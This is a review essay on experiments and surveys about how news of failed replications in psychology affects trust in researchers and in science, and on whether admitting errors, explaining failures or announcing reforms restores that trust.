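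Which lab had run the replication made no meaningful difference to participants' judgments, although it probably should have. A successful replication is more convincing when it comes from another lab, because a lab that repeats its own study may repeat its own mistakes and has an interest in succeeding. For failures the argument partly reverses, because a lab has little to gain from announcing that its own finding did not hold up. Participants' prior beliefs were related to how credible they found the study, but not to how trustworthy they found the researcher.

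Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues tested whether readers judge women more harshly than men when their work fails to replicate. They recruited 360 people on Mechanical Turk and gave them a made-up news article about real research on whether holding a pen between the teeth, which forces a smile, improves mood. The article reported that a large replication project had either confirmed or failed to confirm the finding, and it named the original researcher as either "Dr. Brian Strack" or "Dr. Karen Strack". Participants had to keep the article on screen for at least two minutes. The main analysis covered the 266 who passed all the attention and memory checks.

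The outcome of the replication affected every rating. People who read about a failure thought Dr. Strack less competent (d = 0.98), less honest and trustworthy (0.91) and less likeable (0.57). They also thought the research less important and less worth funding (0.97), and were less keen to attend a lecture by Dr. Strack or look up more of the work (0.90). The same experiment with 252 psychology students found somewhat smaller effects on most measures, but the effect on perceived honesty and trustworthiness was again 0.91.

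Neither sample showed a significant difference between Brian and Karen, but the study could have missed a smaller bias. With 266 people in four groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if a failure lowered ratings of a woman by about 0.7 standard deviations more than ratings of a man. Among the adults, integrity ratings were about 1.3 points lower after a failure than after a success for Karen, and about 0.8 points lower for Brian. That gap could easily be due to chance, and it was much smaller among the students. The safest conclusion is that readers of both articles thought much less of the researcher after a failure, and that any extra penalty for women is probably small by comparison.

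*Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016), an earlier and much larger survey, suggests a milder reaction. It asked 4,786 American adults to imagine that "Researcher X" had found and published an interesting result. Respondents rated X's ability, X's ethics and the chance that the result was true, then rated all three again after each of eight possible next events. When another researcher replicated the result, belief in it rose by d = 0.57, while X's ratings for ability and ethics rose about half as much (d = 0.27 and 0.28).

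When a replication failed, X's reputation fell slightly to moderately, and the size of the drop depended heavily on how X responded. Respondents judged X most harshly for publishing the result and moving on to other questions (d = −0.50 for ability and −0.40 for ethics), even though nobody in that case had found anything wrong with the result. They seem to have cared more about whether X was trying to find the truth than whether X had been right.

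In *Facets of Trust in Science*, Brohmer, Ceh and colleagues (2024) adapted these scenarios for 564 people in Austria, recruited by quota to resemble the population in selected ways. These participants also judged the researcher separately from the result. They rated a researcher who accepted a critic's methods, or looked into why the two studies disagreed, higher for competence and ethics than they rated the original finding for correctness.

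### Why the drops differ in size

The comparisons between groups, set side by side, show a pattern:

| Experiment | What the two groups read | What they rated | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingen, Study 2 | 39 of 100 findings replicated, or 61 | Psychological science community | 0.22 |
| Anvari and Lakens | Many findings failed, or a neutral text | Past research | 0.29 |
| Wingen, Study 3 | 39 of 100 findings replicated, or 83 | Psychological science community | 0.48 |
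| Wingen, Study 2 | 39 of 100 findings replicated, or 83 | Psychological science community | 0.49 |
| Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues, students | One study failed, or succeeded | Researcher's competence | 0.66 |
| Hendriks and colleagues | One study failed, or succeeded | Researcher's expertise | about 0.84 |
| Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues, adults | One study failed, or succeeded | Researcher's competence | 0.98 |

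Much of the variation in effect size comes from the choice of comparison group. Anvari and Lakens compared bad news with no particular news. The experiments with larger effects compared bad news with good news, so their figures combine the harm of a failure with the benefit of a success. Ebersole and colleagues showed that the benefit is real, since a successful replication raised every rating above its starting point. An effect of d = 0.9 for "failed versus successful replication" therefore doesn't mean that a failure alone lowers trust by 0.9.

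Comparisons with a neutral or expected result give fairly similar estimates for trust in a whole field. Anvari and Lakens found a difference of 0.29 standard deviations, and Wingen found 0.22 between people who read 39 and people who read a number close to what others had guessed. A third estimate comes from comparing Wingen's first two studies. Trust averaged 5.06 in the first study, where participants read no result, and 4.63 among those who read 39 in the second, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. This is only a rough check because participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. All three estimates suggest that news of widespread failures lowers trust in a field by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, a small effect.

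Reactions to a single study are larger partly because participants knew nothing about Dr. Strack except whether a famous result had replicated. Most people have already heard something about psychology from school, the news or a therapist, so a short text has less influence on their view of the field. The news about Dr. Strack was also more relevant to the question because it concerned his own study, while readers who learn that 61 of 100 studies failed to replicate don't learn which researchers ran them.

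It also matters whether the questions are about past or future research. Failed replications test published studies, so they bear most directly on past research. Someone who hears about them can reasonably expect future studies to be better, either because scientists will have learned from the failures or because the next generation will be better trained. This fits the results of Anvari and Lakens's experiment. Among people who read only about the failures, trust in past research fell significantly, but trust in future research did not. Wingen's questions about whether psychologists as a community "do what is right" fall somewhere between past and future, because they concern people who are still working.

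### Is the fall in trust a mistake?

Whether these results show damage to be repaired, as researchers often say, depends on what people believed beforehand. Wingen's participants expected about 61 of 100 findings to replicate, while in the real project only 36% of the original positive results did. People who expected 61 and then read that 39 had replicated learned that psychology's published findings were less reliable than they had thought, so it was reasonable for them to trust those findings less.

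The pattern across groups suggests that trust fell when the news was worse than people expected, although the differences are too uncertain to be sure. People who read that 61 of 100 findings had replicated, the expected number, reported about as much trust (4.94) as people who read no result (5.06). If any mention of replication problems made people suspicious, this group should have lost trust too, since it read that 39 findings had failed. The group most likely to have ended up with too much confidence was the one that read about 83 successful replications, because that result was fictional.

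The fall in trust also looks moderate. In the first study, trust was about 0.18 points higher for every ten additional findings that a person expected to replicate. In the second, reading that ten more findings had replicated raised trust by about 0.14 points. People thus seem to have responded to the news about as strongly as the link between their existing beliefs and their trust would predict. Even those who read that only 39 findings had replicated stayed above the midpoint of the trust scale on average.

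None of this shows that trust fell by the right amount. Ratings on a seven-point scale are not probabilities, and nobody can say how many points trust should fall after a 22-point drop in the replication rate. Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking people for probabilities before and after they hear the news, as *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* does. In that experiment, 73 people with at least a master's degree in a social science estimated the likelihood that a finding about wealth inequality was valid before they learned of a failed replication. With such answers and an estimate of how strong the replication was, researchers can use Bayes' rule to work out whether people changed their minds too much or too little.

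Judgements of character are harder to defend. A low replication rate can result from small samples and the selective publication of positive results, even when individual researchers behave honestly, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they "do what is right". A single failure is weaker evidence still. Suppose that one researcher in five cuts corners, that 75% of these researchers' findings fail to replicate, and that 45% of careful researchers' findings do. Out of 1,000 researchers with one finding each, 200 cut corners and 150 of them have a failure. Of the 800 careful researchers, 360 have a failure too. So:

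chance that a researcher cuts corners, after a failure = 150 / (150 + 360) ≈ 0.29

chance that a researcher cuts corners, after a success = 50 / (50 + 440) ≈ 0.10

In this invented example, a failed replication raises the chance that the researcher cuts corners from 20% to 29%, so most researchers with a failed replication are still careful. More generally, one strong failed replication should change a reader's view of the finding much more than their view of the researcher.

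People in Ebersole and colleagues' survey distinguished in this way between a result and its author after a successful replication, but participants in Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues' experiments did so much less. Students marked Dr. Strack down more for integrity (d = 0.91) than for competence or the importance of the research (0.66 each), although honest researchers often have findings that fail to replicate. Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues argue that the consequences are probably greater than a failed replication can justify. Their argument is good, but it needs two qualifications. They compared a failed replication with a successful one, and a success properly lowers suspicion, so some of the gap is legitimate. The average integrity rating after a failure was also close to the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that participants had become unsure about Dr. Strack rather than convinced that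 the researcher was dishonest.

It may also matter that Ebersole and colleagues asked respondents to rate the truth of the result alongside the researcher's ability and ethics, several times in a row. This encouraged respondents to judge the three separately, and a headline about a failed study doesn't prompt readers to do that.

Average trust also cannot show whether people have become better judges of research. The best response to a replication crisis would be to rely less on findings with weak evidence and as much as before on findings with strong evidence. Somebody who trusts all psychology a little less would produce the same fall in trust on a questionnaire about the field, but would be too sceptical of the findings that hold up.

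### What short online experiments can miss

Most of these participants read one short text and answered questions straight away. Wingen modelled the texts on brief news reports, and suggests that readers with more time and interest might react less negatively to a fuller account. *The “Replication Crisis” and Trust in Psychological Science* also cautions that the texts in the earlier experiments may have told people too little about the crisis and the response to it. The small changes after Chopik and colleagues' lecture are consistent with this idea. But those students, unlike the online participants, had chosen to study psychology, and they answered a week later, when some of the effect may have worn off.

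When people learn that findings failed to replicate, how long their trust stays lower matters more than how far it falls at first. A fall of 0.3 standard deviations is unimportant if it fades within days, but it could add up to a lasting loss if it recurs with every new headline. Experiments in which participants read a single text and immediately answer a questionnaire cannot distinguish between these cases.

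Participants may also guess what the researchers are looking for and answer accordingly. Wingen's participants answered questions about the text, then rated the statement "Psychological research is replicable" just before the questions about trust. Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues told participants that they were studying what the public thinks of scholars in the "reproducibility project". The topic was obvious in both studies, so participants who wanted to be helpful would have known which way to answer.

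There is some evidence that participants were not just trying to please Anvari and Lakens. If they had been, those who read only about failures would probably have lowered their ratings of future research and funding too, but they did not. Participants who guess a study's purpose can also hide an effect. The questions about Dr. Strack repeated the first name, Brian or Karen, and a participant who noticed might have tried not to seem sexist.

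Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the participants in each sample. Some had failed attention checks, left answers missing, or could not recall the researcher's gender. Also among those excluded were 24 adults and 43 students who did not correctly report whether the replication had succeeded, minutes after reading about it. Removing them makes sense in an experiment on how people react to the news once they have taken it in. But ordinary readers also forget and misread, so a real news story would probably have a smaller average effect.

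Finally, few of the samples represent any country's population. Wingen used Mechanical Turk workers partly because they are more varied than students, but they are people who choose to take surveys for money. Anvari and Lakens also ran a pilot survey on how many people had heard of the crisis, but Mede et al. criticise its sample as small and probably biased. The Austrian quota sample is somewhat reassuring, but only about how people judge an individual researcher. The evidence that failed replications lower trust in a whole field comes mostly from volunteers who first heard of the problem during the study.

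## Can admission, explanation or reform restore lost trust?

To test whether an admission, an explanation or a reform restores lost trust, researchers ideally compare three groups: people who read no bad news, people who read only the bad news, and people who read the bad news together with the response. The response helped if people who read it trust more than those who read only the bad news. It fully restored trust only if they trust as much as those who read no bad news. Most experiments on the subject lack one of these groups, so they can show that one response works better than another, but seldom that it fully restores trust.

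### Admitting the error

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) surveyed 281 published scientists. The respondents thought better of a colleague who admitted being wrong after a failed replication than of one who refused, although many scientists worry that admitting an error will make them look incompetent.

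The American public reacted similarly in Ebersole and colleagues' survey. When Researcher X accepted the methods of a failed replication, or tried to find out why the two studies disagreed, people rated X as more competent and ethical than before the failure, even though they had less faith in the result. The Austrian follow-up, *Facets of Trust in Science*, gives figures for each reaction. They show how far ratings moved from those X received for simply publishing an interesting finding:

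| What happened next | Competence | Ethics | Correctness of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another researcher failed to replicate the finding | −0.51 | −0.31 | −0.53 |
| The same, and X criticised the new study's methods and dismissed it | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.59 |
| The same, and X accepted the methods and said the original might be wrong | −0.05 | 0.23 | −0.51 |
| The same, and X began a study of why the results differed | 0.33 | 0.47 | −0.17 |
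| X's own replication failed, and X published it | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.42 |
| X's own replication failed, and X dismissed it and did not publish | −0.73 | −0.72 | −0.66 |

(Because the same people rated every scenario, these figures divide the average change by the spread of individual changes. They are comparable with one another but not with the d values for separate groups.)

When X accepted the criticism, X regained nearly all of the perceived competence lost, but belief in the finding stayed as low as it was after the failure alone. This is roughly how a careful reader should respond, because X's acceptance is evidence about X and does not support the finding. Starting a new study also raised X's reputation, which is reasonable. But it made people more confident in the finding too, which is harder to defend because X had only begun to investigate.

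Participants rated twelve of these scenarios in a row, but people reading a news story usually see only one reaction. Fetterman and a colleague later ran five experiments that came closer to how people read news, with 2,420 Americans in the final samples. Each participant read a made-up news story about a professor whose finding another researcher had failed to replicate. The professor might say "it looks like I was wrong about the effect", say the effect was still real, or give no comment, according to the University of Houston's *Common*, an announcement of the results.

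Participants saw the professor who admitted the error as more expert, more honest and more benevolent than the one who refused or declined to comment. This held for a psychologist and for a professor of medicine. Because "no comment" can sound evasive, the story in the last experiment said instead that nobody had asked the professor for a response, and participants still rated the professor who admitted the error more highly.

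The benefit did not reliably extend beyond the professor. Trust in science, psychology and medicine did not differ significantly between people who read an admission and people who read the other replies. Admission sometimes raised support for funding the professor's own research, but not for funding the field. In the last experiment, people who read an admission were slightly less willing to fund science than those who read that nobody had asked the professor. This may be a chance result, since they were no less willing to fund psychology, the professor's own field.

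In the announcement, Fetterman emphasises a *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into steps. Admission made the professor seem more trustworthy, and people who found the professor more trustworthy also trusted science more, so the analysis estimates that admission raises trust in science through trust in the professor. But the experimenters randomised only the first step. People who already trust science probably think better of any scientist they read about, which would link the two kinds of trust even if the admission changed nobody's view of science. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is safer evidence, and it showed no reliable gain in trust in science. There is little reason to expect a large gain, because one professor's candour is weak evidence about a whole field.

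Admission may also help only when there is something to admit. In the second study of *No harm in being self-corrective*, German-speaking participants read an interview with a researcher, Dr Kugler, that mentioned no failed replication. Kugler called an earlier result preliminary, called it definite, or did not comment on how certain it was. Participants rated Kugler on six-point scales:

| What Kugler said about the result | Integrity and benevolence | Credibility of future research |
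|---|---|---|
| It was preliminary | 5.00 | 4.28 |
| Nothing | 4.79 | 4.24 |
| It was definite | 4.23 | 3.63 |

The difference between self-criticism and silence was not significant, but claiming certainty clearly did harm. The team's first study had compared self-criticism only with an explicit denial of doubt, so the apparent benefit of self-criticism may have been due to the harm done by overconfidence. These results are consistent with those of Fetterman's experiments if readers interpret silence differently in the two settings. Readers may take silence after a failed replication as a refusal to face the evidence, but they have no reason to do so when nobody has challenged the finding.

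Admitting a study's limits can lower trust in its results. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,034 people. In the first, people who saw scientists as more aware of the limits of their knowledge also found them more trustworthy. But when a scientist described the limitations of a study's methods and results, people trusted and believed the results less, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024).

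The researchers had expected the opposite. Some of that drop may be appropriate, because a study with serious limitations deserves less belief than one without them. But readers would be mistaken to take routine limitations, which every study has, as signs of unusually poor work. The newspaper suggests that many do, and cites 2019 data in which a third of adults did not see science as a process of repeated testing and revision.

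### Explaining what went wrong

When many findings fail to replicate, no single researcher can apologise for all of them, but psychologists can explain the failures. They have offered two main explanations, questionable research practices and *hidden moderators*. Hidden moderators are unnoticed differences between the original study and the replication that strengthen or weaken an effect, such as the participants' state of mind or a small change in procedure.

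In Wingen's fourth study, all participants read that only 39 of 100 findings had replicated. Some then read that researchers chase spectacular results, for example by repeating an experiment until a surprising effect appears, and leave duller results unpublished. Others read that hidden factors are very hard to control when studying human beings. The rest read no explanation. Average trust in the psychological science community, on the seven-point scale, was 4.45 among those who read about the questionable practices, 4.80 among those who read about hidden factors and 4.76 among those who read no explanation.

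People who read about hidden factors trusted psychologists more than people who read about questionable practices did (d = 0.31). But they trusted them almost the same amount as people who read no explanation (d = 0.03), so the study found no sign that the more innocent explanation restored trust. Reading about questionable practices may have lowered trust compared with reading no explanation, but that difference (d = 0.25) was not significant. Each group had just over 90 people, so the study had a good chance of detecting a difference from the group without an explanation only if it was about 0.4 or larger.

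Criticism of researchers' practices did little further harm in Anvari and Lakens's experiment, where the questions were about past research. Wingen's questions were about psychologists themselves, so participants who read about questionable practices had good reason to rate psychologists lower.

Wingen notes that researchers still disagree about how much each of these explanations contributes to low replicability. Psychologists should not choose between them based on which one readers will prefer. If they blamed hidden moderators only because that made the profession look better, they would be asking for trust that psychology might not deserve.

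### Announcing reforms

In Anvari and Lakens's experiment, reading about questionable practices and reforms seemed to lower trust in future research, even though reforms are meant to improve that research. People who read about both, as well as replication failures, trusted future research less than the control group did (d = 0.25), while those who read only about the failures did not trust it significantly less.

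This is weak evidence that the reforms themselves did harm. The control group had read no bad news, so the comparison combines the effect of the reforms with the effect of the failures. The fairer comparison is with people who read only the bad news, and reading about the reforms as well did not raise trust above their level. *No harm in being self-corrective* points out that the reform text opened with replication failures, while the other texts opened with the history of psychology, so the bad news may have made a stronger impression. Readers may also have been dismayed that the proposed practices were not already standard, or thought them too weak.

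Wingen's third study tested one reform, greater transparency, more directly. Some participants who read that 39 of 100 findings had replicated also read that psychologists have since adopted open science practices. Their trust averaged 4.80, compared with 4.66 among participants who read only that 39 had replicated and 5.27 among those who read that 83 had. Reading about the new practices therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap between the other two groups.

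The difference of 0.14 points was not significant (d = 0.11, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.39). This result is compatible with slight harm, no effect or a useful benefit. Wingen would have needed about 1,000 people in each group, instead of about 100, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11.

Perhaps participants wanted proof that the reforms had worked. Wingen's fifth study tested this possibility using fictitious results from a second replication project. All three groups read that 39 of 100 findings had replicated in a project published in 2015. Two of the groups also read that questionable practices had caused the failures, that psychologists had since become more transparent, and that a new project in 2018 had tested 100 more recent studies. One of these groups read that 83 of the more recent studies had replicated, and the other read that only 41 had.

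Trust averaged 4.54 among people who read that the replication rate had recovered to 83, 4.32 among those who read that it was still low, and 4.35 among those who read only the 2015 result. The recovery group did not differ significantly from either of the others (d = 0.19 and 0.15). In the earlier studies, people who read a figure of 83 instead of 39 reported trust about 0.6 points higher. Here the difference was only about 0.2 points, apparently because the high figure followed a low one.

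The comparison across studies is rough, since the participants were different people and the estimates are imprecise. The trust questionnaire was also less reliable in the fifth study, which makes a real difference harder to find. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answered its five items, was 0.73, down from 0.92 in the second study (1 is perfect). If the pattern is real, a sensible explanation is that participants may have doubted the reported jump from 39 to 83 in three years, which was in fact false.

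*The "Replication Crisis" and Trust in Psychological Science* tested a much fuller account. The researchers recruited people in Germany, mostly in person, and analysed answers from 390 of them. Everyone watched an animated video of about seven and a half minutes on how psychologists do research, why findings fail to replicate and what questionable practices are. Half saw a longer version, with another three and a half minutes on reforms, covering preregistration, open data and the changes that professional societies, funders, universities and teachers had made to support them.

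People who saw the longer video trusted psychological researchers more, with an average of 5.2 out of 7 compared with 5.0 (d = 0.26). They also trusted current findings more, at 5.3 compared with 5.0 (d = 0.21). But they trusted findings from before the crisis much less, at 3.7 compared with 4.4, a gap of roughly half a standard deviation. The video about reforms slightly reduced trust in past and current findings taken together.

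This is a better result than a general rise in trust would have been. People who learn that researchers have adopted new safeguards should rely less on old findings and more on new ones. If the extra minutes had merely put viewers in a good mood, trust in old findings should have risen too. But current findings deserve the extra trust only if they replicate more often, which a list of new rules cannot show. The questions may also have exaggerated the contrast, because participants rated findings from "before the replication crisis" and "current" findings within a few minutes of each other.

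The results of the video experiment and Wingen's transparency study are statistically compatible, although they seem to disagree. The video raised trust in researchers by 0.26, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.46 that overlaps most of Wingen's interval. The true effect could be about 0.2 in both experiments, but Wingen's groups were too small to detect an effect of that size.

The studies may also have found different results because their messages and participants differed. Wingen's texts had at most 307 words and Anvari and Lakens's had about 160, which leaves little room to explain how a reform addresses the cause of a failure. The video also showed that institutions had changed their rules, which is more convincing than a statement that researchers have become more open. People who agree to watch an eleven-minute video about research methods are probably more interested in science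 than people who do short tasks online for 60 cents. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people from one population to a short or a long version of the same message.

Every viewer of the video saw the bad news, so the experiment cannot show whether the account of reforms fully restored trust. It also measured trust straight after the video. *The influence of communication about the replication crisis on public trust* (2025), a later abstract from a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), is less hopeful. It reports that communication about the crisis, questionable practices and open science reduced public trust in science. The abstract gives no figures and does not say whether news of open science lowered trust by itself or only alongside the bad news.

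Individual researchers gain much more from promising reform. In the first study of *No harm in being self-corrective*, participants read an interview in which a Dr Romberg described proposed reforms and said he would apply none, some or many of them in his own work. Those who read "none" rated the credibility of his future research at about 2.9 out of 6, compared with about 4.2 for "some" and 4.3 for "many".

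A researcher who refuses reforms sets a low bar for comparison, so the second study added one who was still undecided. The researcher who promised reforms still scored higher than the undecided one for credibility (4.31 compared with 3.76) and for integrity and benevolence (4.98 compared with 4.38), differences of about 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations. But indecision isn't neutral either, especially just after the researcher has explained why the reforms would help, and the study had no group in which reforms weren't mentioned.

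It is slightly worrying that "some" worked as well as "many". Participants rewarded a statement of intent that required nothing of Romberg, and they could not check whether he kept to it. Such a promise is some evidence of good character, but it would be stronger evidence if careless researchers found it harder to make.

### Showing people stronger studies

In surveys, most people say that openness would increase their trust. *Facets of Trust in Science* cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which 57% of Americans said they would trust findings more if scientists made their data public. It also cites a German survey in which 74% said the same about open data and methods. In the paper's own scenarios, ratings of Researcher X rose after X shared data and materials.

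Experiments in which people read about a study done with or without open science practices have given mixed results. Readers with an academic background trusted findings more when a summary highlighted these practices. A German experiment with lay readers found no benefit in its main analysis. Badges that mark a paper as open raised trust among teachers and scientists, but less so among the general public.

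Lay readers may not know what open science practices are for. A team in Austria tested this idea in a representative survey of 276 people, some of whom read a short introduction to open science before they read summaries of psychological findings. According to a conference abstract, SIPS's *Trust in (open) science* (2025), the practices did not raise trust even among people who had read the introduction. The abstract also suggests that people could use such signs of openness to make misinformation look credible. A badge is valuable mainly because it lets others check the result. Sharing data does not make a result correct, so readers who give a badge little weight may not be making much of a mistake.

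People seem to notice how much evidence supports a result. Waldauf, Dreber and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility of Science. Relevance of Large-Team Science*, showed more than 7,500 people in seven countries similar versions of one result, which came from a small study by a single team, a study with a large sample, or a study that 21 teams had run independently. Overall, participants found both the large study and the 21-team study more credible, more generalisable and more relevant to society than the small one. The pattern appeared in some countries but not in others.

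Public trust rightly rises with sample size, because larger samples produce fewer flukes and more accurate estimates. But Waldauf and colleagues' participants did not rate the 21-team study significantly differently from the large one. Like the participants in Hendriks and colleagues' experiment, they seem to have given no extra credit for independent testing. The results suggest how psychologists might earn trust with new studies, but they do not show whether such studies would restore trust lost over old ones, because participants had not first read about failures.

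### Would it be better not to tell people?

If news of failures lowers trust and news of reforms restores little of it, institutions might seem better off staying silent. Hyde's philosophical article *Lying increases trust in science* (2025) starts from a "transparency paradox", in which trust in science requires transparency, but transparency about science, medicine and government can reduce trust. Hyde's solution is that trust rises when institutions are open about good news and falls when they are open about bad news, such as conflicts of interest or failed experiments.

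An institution that cared only about trust would then have a reason to hide bad news and invent good news. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less*, Hyde's popular version of the argument, describes the case for such a "noble lie". Some people wrongly believe that good scientists never have conflicts of interest. An honest disclosure may therefore make them distrust a scientist who has done nothing wrong, a mistake that a lie would prevent.

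In *Lying increases trust in science*, Hyde calls it a problem that lying is currently the best way to increase trust, and does not recommend it. Hyde attributes the problem to the public's idealised view of science. People who think scientists are infallible will see ordinary failure as a scandal. Hyde proposes teaching them how science works, so that honesty does less damage to trust. In *There is a cost to being honest about science* (2025), Hyde says the aim is for people to trust science "as much as it deserves", which matches Seyd's idea of warranted trust and excludes trust gained by lying.

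Wingen had already rejected concealment on two grounds. Psychologists who hid low replicability would violate the American Psychological Association's ethics code, and if they were caught, they might lose more trust than honesty would have cost. The Austrian survey gives a rough idea of how the second argument works. On its scales from 0 to 10, X's rating for competence fell by 0.31 points when X published a failed replication of X's own work, and by 1.92 when X dismissed the failure and did not publish it. Suppose that X's rating stays the same if nobody finds out. Then hiding the failure protects X's reputation for competence only if:

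chance of discovery × 1.92 < 0.31

that is, if the chance of discovery is below about 16%. For ethics there is no such threshold. Publishing the failure *raised* X's rating by 0.34 points, while hiding it lowered the rating by 2.07. These numbers describe one imaginary researcher and should not be applied directly to a whole discipline, but they show that Hyde's rule is too simple. The same bad news can help or harm a scientist's reputation, depending on who reveals it and how the scientist responds.

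Other writers are more optimistic about openness. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Trust isn't given, it's earned* describes how a panel at a meeting of Nobel laureates urged scientists to admit uncertainty, correct mistakes quickly and resist hype. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Sharing failures boosts perceptions of scientists and public support for science* summarises research in which sharing failures improved how people saw scientists. The experiments on admission support this advice for individual scientists, but the evidence on whole fields fits Hyde's view better, since news of widespread failures lowered trust and most attempts to repair it had little measurable effect.

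Hyde's remedy is plausible but largely untested. Encouragingly, Austrians who had just read the scenarios rated replication studies as more important to scientific progress than people who had not yet read them (6.16 out of 7 compared with 5.60). This shows that a little information can change what people value in research, but not that it reduces the loss of trust when findings fail. An experiment could test this by teaching some people how often sound research produces failures, then telling everyone about a low replication rate and comparing how much trust falls in each group.

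The lessons would also have to be accurate. Researchers often go on citing a finding that has failed to replicate without mentioning the failure, so simply assuring people that science corrects itself could mislead them.

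## Has the replication crisis lowered trust in science outside experiments?

Outside an experiment, news of failed replications can affect people's trust only if they come across it, take it in and remember it. Most people seem never to have come across it.

### How many people have heard of it?

The best evidence comes from a nationally representative telephone survey of 1,008 people in Germany in August 2018, which Mede, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) analysed in *The “replication crisis” in the public eye*. Interviewers explained that scientists repeat studies to see whether they get the same results. They then said that a certain number of recent replications in one field, chosen at random from biology, economics, medicine and psychology, had not produced the same results.

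More than 75% of respondents had not heard of replication failures. The true share may be higher, because some people claim to recognise a news story they have never seen. Respondents with university degrees, older people and those in frequent contact with science were more likely to have heard of these failures.

Two other findings suggest low awareness. In Anvari and Lakens's pilot survey, only 9.5% of 201 people felt well informed about a reproducibility crisis in psychology. Google searches for the replication crisis rose about twentyfold between September 2015 and November 2019, but over that period people searched for it only 22% as often as for "open science", which is not a widely known term either.

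When the German interviewers then asked everyone about the failures, about 80% agreed that errors and their correction are part of science, and 65% agreed that replication shows quality assurance at work. Only 18% agreed that the failures show "you cannot trust science and research".

The survey shows that most Germans reacted calmly to a mild account of the problem, and the wording probably helped. Interviewers had just described replication as a normal part of research, and they avoided the word "crisis". They also spoke of "a certain number" of failures, which could mean three studies or half of all studies, and in Wingen's experiments people's trust depended on the number. Respondents might have reacted differently to a headline saying that most psychology findings had failed to replicate.

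Supporters of the AfD, a right-wing populist party, were much more likely to see the failures as a reason for distrust. They averaged 3.52 on a five-point scale of agreement, compared with 2.61 for everyone else, a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations. With age, education and other characteristics held constant, the gap was 0.76 points, and could plausibly be between 0.3 and 1.2. Agreement also rose with age, by about half a point for every 35 years.

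AfD supporters were not significantly more likely than other people to have heard of the replication failures. Mede and colleagues therefore suspect that many of them already distrusted science and took the news as confirmation, perhaps when they first heard it from the interviewer.

People who already knew about the failures were no more inclined to distrust science because of them than people who had not known. But the interviewers had just told everyone about the failures, so this compares people who had known for some time with people who had only just heard. It cannot show how much either group would have trusted science without the news.

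### Has trust in science fallen?

*The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, *Nature*, July 2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that trust is high worldwide but has dropped in certain groups. One of the largest studies behind that conclusion, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Country averages ranged from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt, all above the midpoint. Worldwide, 57% of people thought most scientists were honest and 11% thought they were dishonest. The researchers ran the survey only once, so it cannot show whether trust had risen or fallen.

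Newer data do show a fall. For the third edition of its Global Monitor, released in October 2026, the British health foundation Wellcome (2026) surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. Eurasia Review's *Trust In Science Falls Fastest Among Those Left Behind* (2026) tracks the 108 countries surveyed in 2018, 2020 and 2025. The share of people with at least some trust in science rose during the pandemic and then fell below its 2018 level, while the share with little or no trust grew from 13% to 19%. Mark Henderson, a Wellcome executive, said there had been no "wholesale collapse", which seems fair for a net loss of five percentage points in seven years.

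Trends in trust differ widely between regions. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Umfrage in über 100 Ländern* reports that trust fell across all three survey waves in sub-Saharan Africa but ended above 2018 levels in western and southern Europe. Pew Research Center's *Americans' confidence in scientists* (2026) provides a separate US series on confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests.

| Survey | Who answered, and what the figure counts | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 |
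|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | 108 countries: at least some trust in science | 77% | 80% | 72% |
| Wellcome | Worldwide: a lot of trust in scientists | 34% | 43% | 32% |
| Wellcome | Germany: a lot of trust in science | 54% | 67% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center | Americans: at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists | – | 87% | 77% |
| Pew Research Center | Republicans and those leaning Republican | – | 85% | 65% |
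| Pew Research Center | Democrats and those leaning Democratic | – | 91% | 90% |

Americans' confidence in scientists rose from a low of 73% in October 2023 to 76% a year later, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024).

The General Social Survey has asked Americans about their confidence in the scientific community since 1973, including the years when psychologists argued most about replication. The share with at least some confidence stayed above 80% for five decades. The share with "a great deal" of confidence dropped sharply in 2022, years after the Reproducibility Project made headlines. If the replication crisis had badly damaged Americans' trust in science, signs should have appeared in the 2010s.

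Pearson reports that the share of British people who trust science "a lot" fell from 63% in 2020 to 34% in a survey published in April 2026. Part of this drop may be due to a change of method. According to a footnote in More in Common's *Institutional trust Science*, the 2020 figure comes from a different survey, which reached 1,000 people by landline and included Northern Ireland.

Recent national surveys in the German-speaking countries show no collapse in trust either. In Germany, forsa (2026) found that trust in science remained high, at 75%. In Austria, OeAD's *Science Barometer 2025* (2026) found that 74% had strong trust in science, slightly more than the year before. In Switzerland, 60% had strong trust, a level that Schäfer, Mede and Metag (2025) call stable in *Wissenschaftsbarometer 2025* despite a small rise in sceptics.

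### Why these trends cannot settle the question

A flat trend could easily hide a real effect of replication failures, because so few people have heard of them. Suppose a quarter of the public hears the news, and their trust falls by 0.3 standard deviations, about what experiments on a whole field found, and never recovers. Average trust across the population then falls by:

0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 standard deviations

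If trust follows a bell curve and 77% of people had confidence in scientists beforehand, about 75% would have it afterwards. Two surveys of 1,000 people each can differ by nearly four percentage points through chance alone, so they would probably not detect a two-point drop. Even two points is a high estimate, because it assumes that people who lose trust in psychology lose just as much trust in science as a whole.

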